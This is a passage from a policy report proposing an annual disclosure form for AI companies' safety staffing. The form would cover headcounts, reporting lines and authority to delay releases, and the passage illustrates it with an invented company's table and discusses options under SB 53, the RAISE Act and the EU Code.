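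Companies also organise safety work differently. At Magic, engineers run important safety tests alongside their other duties, while a larger company might have a separate team. Counting staff in full-time equivalents accounts for part of this difference, but an engineer who fixes a bug that is also a security risk can't easily divide that time between product work and safety. A company that replaces routine reviews with software may also need fewer people, so a falling headcount could mean either better tools or weaker checks.

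A harder problem is that the size of a safety team is a poor measure of its influence. Google's reviewers could sometimes persuade executives to refuse a product, while a much larger team that only writes advice might never do so. A law that required only a headcount could even make things worse by encouraging companies to hire advisers instead of giving existing staff more authority.

These objections are good reasons not to rank companies by headcount or set a minimum number of staff, but much weaker reasons to keep staff numbers secret. A company's revenue doesn't show whether its products are good either, but investors still want to know it and read it alongside other figures. Staff numbers would be useful in the same way if companies also had to disclose what decisions those staff could make.

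### What a better disclosure would contain

A useful form could fit on two pages. For a fixed date each year, a company would report:

- the headcount and full-time equivalent for each group, with employees and contractors separate
- how many people worked on catastrophic risk, using a legal definition such as California's, and how many on other kinds of safety
- how many people joined, left or transferred since the last report
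- whom each group reports to, and whether it can delay or stop a release
- how many releases the reviewers delayed or refused, and how often an executive overruled them
- the computing power available for safety research, as an amount and as a share of the company's total that year
- any change in definitions, with the previous year's figures recalculated to match

The invented company from the start of this report dissolved its central team and recruited more champions. If only the central team could delay a release, nobody would have that authority after the change unless the company reassigned it, which is why the groups and their authority matter.

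| Group | People before | People after | Full-time equivalent before | Full-time equivalent after | Can delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central team | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | Yes |
| Specialists in product departments | 20 | 32 | 20 | 32 | No |
| Champions | 60 | 90 | 15 | 22.5 | No |
| Total | 100 | 122 | 55 | 54.5 | |

Headcount grew by 22% and the amount of work barely changed, but the number of people who could delay a release fell from 20 to zero. A reader of the full form would notice this immediately.

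Some of the information would need protection. A detailed breakdown by project could reveal what a company is building, and publishing junior staff's names could expose them to harassment or recruitment by spies. Reporting only totals for each group would avoid most of these risks. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already let companies redact trade secrets from required documents if they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

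New York could probably introduce such a form most easily. The RAISE Act lets the state's AI office consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". The law's examples don't include staffing, but the list is open-ended. In Europe, the AI Office could ask signatories how they decided that their resources were appropriate, because the Code requires them to keep records of key decisions about managing systemic risk. The answers might stay confidential. California would probably need a new law, because the yearly review of SB 53 that starts in 2027 covers which models and developers count as "frontier", not what they must disclose about their staff.
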